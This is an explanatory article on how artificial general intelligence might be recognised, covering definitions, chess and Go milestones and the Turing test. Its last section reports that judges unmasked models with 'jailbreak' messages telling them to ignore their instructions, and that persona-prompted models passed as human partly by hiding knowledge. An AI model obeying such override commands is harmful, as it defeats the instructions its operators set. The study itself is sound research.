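# Criteria and tests for recognising artificial general intelligence, and how they have held up

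## What it takes to recognise general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as filtering spam, playing chess or flagging credit card fraud. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Several companies say AGI is their goal, and in September 2026 some business leaders declared that it had arrived. However, researchers have never agreed on how to tell whether a system is AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Most of the disagreement is about what "matches", "people" and "wide" should mean in the definition above.

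### Where the term came from

In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms races that molecular manufacturing and automated armies might set off. He meant machines at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could reason with general knowledge and replace a person at almost any stage of industrial or military work. They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

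Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied to an email request with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later and, in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), described the earlier use as "in passing". That slightly understates it, since Gubrud had given a demanding definition.

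The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the name "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychology of testing, which has a definition of it.

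### Criterion, test and forecast

Arguments about AGI often confuse criteria, tests and forecasts. Learning to drive illustrates the difference. A criterion is a statement of what must be true, for example, that a competent driver can take a car through ordinary traffic without endangering anyone. A test is a procedure that yields evidence about whether someone meets the criterion, such as a forty-minute drive with an examiner. A forecast is a claim about when something will happen, for example, that a learner will have her licence by June.

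Any of these can be faulty while the others are sound. An examiner may pass a dangerous driver even if the idea of competent driving is sound. If the niece gets her licence in May from an examiner who passes everybody, the forecast was right, but the licence doesn't show that she drives well. Forecasts about AGI depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide when a forecasting question has its answer. If those rules rely on a weak test, the forecast only predicts that test's result.

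### The choices inside every criterion

Published definitions of AGI sound alike but differ in the details. Toner lists several in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*. OpenAI has described AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and the researcher François Chollet as a system that efficiently acquires skills outside its training data. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

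The list of tasks a machine must perform to count as generally intelligent has shrunk over the years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". After robots proved poor at handling objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks, as Mitchell told Scientific American, and narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

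The reference human is the person or group with whom the system is compared. A median adult, a graduate and a leading surgeon set very different standards. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes the 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who chose a well-educated adult. No single human meets an expert standard on every task, because the expert is a different person for each task.

**Average or worst case.** *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalises three kinds of criterion. Let μ be the mix of tasks (how much weight each one carries) and Π(τ, A) the score of system A on task τ. An average criterion uses the expected score, E[Π(τ, A)], over tasks drawn from μ. A worst-case criterion uses the lowest score on any task, so adding one freakish task can make any system fail. An intermediate criterion requires the system to reach a pass mark θ on nearly all tasks: P(Π(τ, A)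 ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated share of failures.

**Reliability.** A system that succeeds only half the time may be impressive but still useless to an employer. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can work alone for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

Definitions of AGI involve a choice about whether to judge a system with or without tools, and often leave that choice unstated. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* illustrates this with three answers to the question of when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The normal answer is the 1960s. Another is the Stone Age, because humans already had the brains and lacked only the surroundings. The third is never, because no one person shut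 in a room with a scratchpad could produce a working plan.

A model's test score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Some people respond to a poor result by saying that the model is already intelligent enough and lacks only the right harness. Todd doubts this in *Do we already have AGI?*, because some gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and adds that if nobody has built the right harness yet, nobody has AGI yet. The opposite mistake is to credit one model with the combined achievements of several.

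The table below gives invented scores for an invented system. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

| Task | Median adult | Expert in that task | System, no tools | System, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering medical questions | 40 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Writing short computer programs | 10 | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Summarising a contract | 60 | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 80 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
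| Recalling last week's instructions | 70 | 80 | 10 | 75 |
| **Average** | **52** | **88** | **60** | **81** |

Without tools, the system averages 60, which beats the median adult's 52 but falls short of the experts' 88. Tools narrow the gap with the experts to seven points. If the system has to match the median adult on every task, it fails even with tools, but only because of the unfamiliar game. A criterion built around office work might leave the game out, and the system with tools would then pass on every remaining task. That pass also depends on counting the harness, the software around the model, because the rise in recall from 10 to 75 comes from a notes file that the harness keeps. A judge interested in the bare model would exclude that gain.

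If passing requires success on 80% of attempts at every task, the system fails with or without tools. The median adult also fails, reaching 80% only on the game.

Verdicts on real systems also vary with the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under the family based on task performance. The systems did not meet three of the other definitions, and the economic one could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author did all the sorting and scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the verdicts differed even though the evidence was the same.

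### How a test can mislead

A false positive occurs when a system passes a test without meeting the criterion, and a false negative occurs when a system meets the criterion but fails the test. In a driving test, for example, a poor driver might pass by memorising the examiner's route, while a good driver might panic and fail.

The memorised route has a close counterpart in AI called contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that the SAT and the bar exam cannot distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. A human with the same score can probably do many related things that the machine cannot. Chollet objects that, even without copied items, enough training data can produce skill at a type of task without any general reasoning ability, so a high score on a familiar type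 of problem is weaker evidence than the same score on a new one. Keeping the questions secret deals with contamination but only partly addresses Chollet's objection.

False negatives get less attention and are hard to rule out. A poor harness, a clumsy prompt or a ban on note-taking can each hide an ability the system has, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

Tests also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) treats this as a problem with a test's range, because a benchmark is no use for an agent that can do none of its tasks, or all of them. Saturating a test does not establish that a system has met the criterion behind it, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns against reading saturation of that benchmark as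 proof of AGI. McPherson is more critical still of tests with a single task and a pass or fail result, because they do not show how close a failing system came, and success at one task cannot show the ability to adapt to others.

"Calibration" has two senses in this subject. A calibrated forecast is one whose stated probabilities match how often such events happen: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. Majumdar states the condition exactly, for a system that predicts its own success. For every band I of stated confidence c,

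|P(success | c in I) − E[c | c in I]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The same formula works for human forecasters. It takes many resolved questions to apply it, though, and the arrival of AGI is one event, so a forecaster's record has to come from other questions.

A criterion is calibrated if someone has checked it against known cases, so that ordinary people pass it and plainly narrow programs fail it. The 80% rule applied to the table above is badly calibrated because the median adult fails it. "Better than people at arithmetic" is also badly calibrated, because a pocket calculator passes it. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The level of a system's abilities and their breadth are therefore separate measurements.

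### Whether "human-level" means anything

Majumdar argues that there is no human level to check a criterion against. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, a way to add up abilities, or how much time and resources to allow for the comparison. On this view, a human baseline, meaning the measured score of real people on the same test under the same conditions, would not solve the problem, because human competence is fitted to a particular environment and people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Majumdar therefore treats "human-level" as a sociological comparison that cannot define anything.

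The formal version treats AGI as a relation between a system, a mix of tasks, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. Majumdar proves that the same system can qualify under one mix and fail under another. The proof uses a task the system does well and one it does badly, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The system qualifies if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. Majumdar also proves that giving slightly more weight to a task the system fails can bring it below the standard for breadth. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that names no mix of tasks is undefined rather than false.

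The natural reply is that a vague threshold can still have clear cases on either side. No particular number of hairs marks the start of baldness, yet some people are plainly bald. A pocket calculator is not AGI on any sensible mix of tasks, and a system that beat every expert at everything would be AGI on every such mix. Majumdar's first proof does not refute this, because it puts all the weight on a single task, which cannot measure breadth.

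The theorem about small changes supports the reply. Suppose a system fails on 2% of tasks and the criterion tolerates 10%. If no set of tasks gains or loses more than 8 percentage points of weight, the failure rate cannot rise above 10%, and the system still passes. A tiny shift can make a system fail the criterion only if its failure rate was already close to the limit. Majumdar writes of "arbitrarily small" changes, but the proof requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate δ.

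The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Goertzel had conceded part of this long before, saying that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but he added that some are more general than others, which is enough to answer Gopnik's objection.

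It is less useful for the systems of 2026. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, easy to point at from a distance but confusing from inside, and thinks the best systems are now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. These systems are far above people in some abilities and far below them in others, so definitions that once looked likely to be met at about the same time no longer do. Toner cites serious claims that AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away.

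## Chess and Go: milestones that were reached and then discounted

For about forty years, chess was the best-known test of machine intelligence. It has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and many strong human players to compare a program with. Monty Newborn, who organised computer chess tournaments, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that the founders of AI wanted a problem for studying how intelligent computers could be and "somehow, they backed into chess". Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that great chess playing contained the core of human intellectual behaviour. They thought that whoever worked out its principles could apply them to everything else that takes intelligence. Feigenbaum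 and McCorduck add that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

### The early predictions

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted four developments within ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", a phrase so loose that the prediction could hardly fail. Simon had given the paper as a talk in November 1957. Its boldest claim, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), was that in "a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive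 with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Some readers were unimpressed at the time. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism" that told them never to make negative predictions.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true, though strictly speaking no computer has held the world title, because the 1997 match was an exhibition. The prediction that a computer would prove a new theorem took about as long. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott mentions one that a computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996.

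Simon also forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. That reading seems too generous, because even if machines can do every job, people can still have a comparative advantage in the ones that are more efficient to leave to them. The caveat therefore qualifies Simon's economic forecast but not his technical one, which was wrong.

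Marvin Minsky may never have made the 1970 forecast attributed to him. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a Stanford robot. The article quotes Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being" and be able to grease a car and play office politics. Muehlhauser collects the reasons for doubting the quotation. Minsky denied the words as soon as he saw them in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

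However, Minsky himself had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The disputed quotation exaggerates his timetable more than his general outlook. Darrach also reported that chess programs would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but by the mid-1970s the best played like good amateurs.

Later forecasts about games tended to underestimate computers instead. In January 1988 a reporter asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, according to Scientific American (1990). Ten months later Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. McDermott told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans, and had to retract the claim the following spring.

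### Hofstadter's argument

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put the case for chess as a criterion most clearly in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could beat anyone might exist, but they would have general intelligence, and one of them might answer an invitation to play with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

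Hofstadter's reasoning drew on the work of Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player. Experiments suggested that human experts recognise the kind of position they are looking at, and that this suggests a strategy to them. Programs of the time worked through sequences of moves instead. Hearst argued that programs would never play at the highest level without a general ability to perceive patterns and grasp abstract concepts. Hofstadter added that such an ability cannot be confined to chess, since a mind that can take an overview of a game can also step back from the game itself and find it dull. He concluded that a program that could beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent.

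The argument needs both steps, and Deep Blue refuted the first. It did not test the second, Hofstadter's claim that a mind with a general power of abstraction would not be limited to chess.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game match to Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. It won mainly by search. If a player has b legal moves at each turn, looking d moves ahead produces about b^d lines of play. In chess, b averages about 35, so looking four moves ahead produces 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines.

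The program scored the position at the end of each line. Chess programs start from the value of the pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and adjust for factors such as the safety of the king. The program then worked backwards from these scores, taking the highest available on its own moves and assuming Kasparov would choose the lowest on his. It could skip many lines that could not change the result. The rest of its strength came from speed. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) compares its peak of 330 million positions a second with the few dozen that Kasparov could weigh before a decision.

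Almost none of this was useful for other work, because the scores were about kings and pawns and the custom chips were designed for chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Ernest Davis pointed out that the program couldn't answer even elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Simon had expected a different kind of program. The one he, Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote in the 1950s was meant to imitate how grandmasters think, and it took more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. In 1996 he admitted, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that he had not foreseen that brute force would be enough. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking."

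### How AlphaGo won

After chess, attention turned to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared two months after Kasparov's defeat and explained why Deep Blue's approach would fail at Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on average, so looking four moves ahead means considering 1.6 billion sequences, roughly a thousand times as many as in chess. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look 14 moves ahead.

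Even then, a computer could not have scored the resulting positions, because Go stones have no fixed values and one stone can change who is winning a whole region. Experts judge positions by how the board looks. The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

It took less than nineteen years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaGo learned the judgement that programmers had been unable to write down. One neural network, trained on millions of positions from human games and improved by playing against itself, proposed moves. A second estimated the chance of winning from each position. A search procedure then explored the promising lines and used those estimates to choose among them. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

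AlphaGo's networks could judge only Go positions, but the training method carried over to some extent. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each. In all three games, a program can play itself millions of times in an exact simulation, with a clear result each time. The games researcher Schaeffer had already contrasted the fixed rules and limited scope of games with real life, "where the rules often change". A manager drafting a sick-leave policy, Simon and Newell's own example of a hard problem, cannot try a million drafts and get an undisputed score for each.

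Joanna Bryson told Scientific American that many narrow goals, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

### What Hofstadter said afterwards

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind more than once. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game, he told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought." He now realised that it didn't, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott agreed with him about what the machine did, but called it thinking. Using almost the same image a year later, he wrote that to say Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly.

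By 2013 Hofstadter's verdict in The Dish was "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He thought the program revealed nothing about how people play. The remark understated his concern. Speaking to Google engineers in 2014, he admitted that he had been wrong about chess and said the chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s had first made him doubt that AI was progressing slowly.

In 2023 Hofstadter told the podcaster Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He listed the defeat of Kasparov, the Go programs, machine translation, and systems that answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years even to approach the human mind. His new view is consistent with "so what?", because one narrow win is weak evidence, while a run of wins in very different fields is stronger evidence, especially when a single system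 accounts for several of them, as the language models did.

### Why hard tasks made poor milestones

Pamela McCorduck, the historian of AI, observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it became known as the AI effect. For example, the philosopher John Searle, in The Spokesman-Review, compared Deep Blue's superiority at chess to a pocket calculator's at addition. *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay in Time, said Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. People also stop using the word "AI" for products that have become common, though that is mostly a matter of labelling.

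This is partly because people misjudge which tasks need intelligence. Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Robots still struggled to fold laundry and turn doorknobs long after computers had mastered difficult calculations. Moravec argued that seeing and moving take no conscious effort because they have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. In *Allen Newell*, from *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck describes the belief, held since at least Aristotle, that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence". Chess seemed to be the highest form of reasoning partly because people find it tiring.

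McDermott adds that people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds, so introspection is a poor guide to what a task requires. He notes that Deep Blue could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, takes Moravec's paradox into account by requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

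Researchers also looked for tasks that no narrow program could do. They called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require general intelligence, so that a system that solved one such problem could solve them all. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science, where a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for every other. Mathematicians have proved that NP-complete problems can be converted into one another, but nobody has proved this for AI-complete problems. Most of them have no exact definition, so calling a problem AI-complete is only a hunch.

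Machine translation was a standard example of a task thought to need general intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that in 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning. The specialised translation programs that became widely useful in the 2010s could do little else, which counts against his hunch, at least for everyday translation. Today's language models translate better and can do many other things, so Shannon may have been right about the best translation. Computer vision was another standard example, and programs that classify photographs well turned out to be as narrow as Deep Blue.

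### Moving the goalposts, or learning

Some people accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by naming a feat that would prove intelligence, then naming another once a machine achieves it. The alternative explanation is that people learned from each win that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Chess would have lost its status after 1997 under either explanation, so its loss of status isn't evidence for one over the other.

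The timing of the next criterion is better evidence, because someone who writes down a further requirement before the machine wins cannot have invented it to avoid conceding. The computer scientist Susan Epstein set new challenges in 1999, and Selmer Bringsjord proposed one in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. The table compares these with earlier proposals.

| Who | What a machine would still have to do | When |
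|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Write beautiful music, which he thought needed emotions like ours | 1979, long before chess fell |
| Davis | Abstract and take a higher-level view | After the 1996 match, before Kasparov lost the rematch |
| Paul Saffo, in The Spokesman-Review | Play Go, or fill in a tax form without an audit | February 1996, before Kasparov lost a match |
| McDermott | React creatively to a wide variety of situations | May 1997, days after the defeat |
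| Bringsjord, in The Wilson Quarterly | Write fiction | After the defeat |
| Epstein | Learn, plan, allocate resources and combine kinds of knowledge | 1999, after chess but before Go |

These quotations are a small sample, and some date from before the milestone and others from after it. Davis is the least open to the charge of changing the criterion afterwards. Before a program had beaten the best human, he wrote that even if one later did, a reasoner who could abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers. Saffo, a technology forecaster, gives the sceptics less support. He introduced his suggestions by asking, "what's the new arbitrary measure?"

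People can write down a criterion early and still abandon it when a machine meets it, however, and Go is the clearest case. In 1997 The New York Times stated that victory over a human champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", because Go needed pattern recognition and intuition, which search could not replace. In 2002 David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, still expected Go to teach more than chess about making computers think like people, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing’s Future* (2002). They were right that a winning program would need something like pattern recognition. AlphaGo had it, so anyone who dismissed the program as mere search was ignoring what had changed since Deep Blue. But a program could recognise patterns in Go without having the rest of intelligence.

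It also matters whether the same person changed their criterion. Critics of the sceptics often combine one person's claim about chess with another's about Go and a third's about fiction, which can make the sceptics seem to have changed their criteria when none of them did. Searle's position hardly changed. He required consciousness, and he had argued since 1980 that running a program could not produce it. The charge of moving the goalposts therefore doesn't apply to him, but no performance by a machine could ever meet his requirement.

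Hofstadter, whose views can be followed for more than forty years, lowered his opinion of chess after machines caught up. He did not do the same for music when David Cope's program EMI composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter had it played at the Eastman School of Music alongside a real Chopin mazurka, and many of the teachers there thought the program's piece was the genuine one. He said he was terrified. His reaction suggests that he was not set on protecting human uniqueness regardless of the evidence.

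The best evidence about a winning machine does not depend on the game. Hofstadter had claimed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Once a program could, people had to accept that it was generally intelligent or give up the claim. Giving it up only because they disliked the result would have been an evasion, but they had a much better reason, because Deep Blue couldn't explain what checkmate was, let alone talk about poetry. Such a quick check works only on a system as narrow as Deep Blue. A program that could hold a conversation about chess and poetry would pass it, and Alan Turing had proposed conversation as the test in 1950.

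## The Turing test

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and quickly set it aside. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game that has a definite result.

### How the imitation game works

The first version of the game has three human players. A man and a woman answer questions from an interrogator, who sits in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, so if asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She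 can insist that she is the woman, but the man can make the same claim.

A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the game between a man and a woman, and he substituted this question for "Can machines think?" He was not consistent about the details, and later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man. On the usual reading today, a machine and a person of either sex both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to Turing's paper, points out that the game between the man and the woman still matters for scoring. If men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also fools them in 30 meets Turing's standard.

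Interrogators may ask about anything. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions were requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. A chess program could answer only the last of these. The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. In another of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" might do as well as the summer's day in a sonnet's comparison, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody would like the comparison. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and asks whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to it. A program with a stock of remarks about sonnets might manage the first question, but it would struggle with the one about Mr Pickwick.

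Conversation has an advantage over chess as a test of general ability because the examiner chooses the tasks after the programmers have finished and can change them at any moment.

In one of his specimen questions, Turing has an imaginary machine add 34,957 to 70,764. It pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the mistake, which may be his own slip, but slow and occasionally wrong arithmetic would help a machine pass for a person.

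Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He measured storage in binary digits, so 10^9 is about 125 megabytes. An ordinary PC had far more disk space than that by 2000, but programs that could play this well did not yet exist. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that eventually passed, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing had in mind.

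### Early contests

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, rewarded the most human-seeming program entered, however poor it was. In its first years the organisers limited each conversation to a single topic, whereas Turing's game let the judge ask about anything.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in a series of five-minute conversations that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They took their pass mark of 30% from Turing's forecast that by 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, which he meant as a prediction and not as a standard for passing. The program also posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for poor English and for not knowing things.

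### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen ran a much stricter test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They released the first results as a preprint in 2025, and the full paper appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

Each judge exchanged typed messages on a split screen with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI system, who both tried to seem human. After five minutes at most, the judge had to pick the human, so a system that nobody can distinguish from a person should win half its games. Many earlier experiments showed the judge only one witness at a time. This makes the machine's task easier, because the judge has no person to compare it with and can call everyone human. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had persuaded 77% of judges that it was human in a test of that kind.

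The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages, about four from each side.

The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they were guessing at random or not paying attention, ELIZA would also win half its games, and a 50% score for a language model would not be evidence that it could pass as human.

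Jones and Bergen also varied the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it some recent news and facts about the game. In a longer "persona" prompt, they added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, because the combination did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

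The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not run |
| GPT-5, persona | not run | not run | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not run |
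| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not run |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the real person, in nearly three games out of four. An article in Nature later cited this figure in arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Judges picked LLaMa with the persona about as often as the people it faced. They correctly identified ELIZA as the machine about three times out of four, which shows that they were not simply guessing.

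Without the persona, GPT-4.5's score fell by half. Undergraduates reliably identified both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa when the models had only the basic prompt, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. However, Turing's forecast set a mark much lower than 50%, because it allowed judges to be right up to 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that mark even with the basic prompt, when judges correctly identified it in 64% of games. ELIZA, a 1960s program, nearly met it among the Prolific judges, who identified it 73% of the time, so the mark is too low for a criterion of general intelligence.

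For the 15-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new people through Prolific and did not let judges finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. It won 89 of 150 games. That result is at the edge of statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude that GPT-5 matched the human witnesses than that it beat them. LLaMa won 84 of 151. LLaMa and ELIZA both had win rates about ten percentage points lower than in the five-minute games with Prolific judges. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, though neither drop is conclusive.

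### What the judges asked

Turing expected interrogators to ask about mathematics, chess and poetry. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking witnesses about their day or their job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style, such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation, while some said they just had a feeling.

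Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the models had learned from a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as a command to ignore them. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better at judging to begin with.

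Judges were also unusually accurate when they decided that a witness was human because the witness didn't know something. Ignorance would have seemed like a machine's weakness in 1950, but by 2025 a model had to hide some of its knowledge to pass as human, much as Turing's imaginary machine would have benefited from getting its sum wrong.

These details limit what we can conclude from the 73% figure. An interrogator in the imitation game can test almost any mental ability, but each game tests only the abilities the interrogator asks about. Four questions, mostly about someone's day, test small talk. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can do much more than that, but the evidence comes from other tests.

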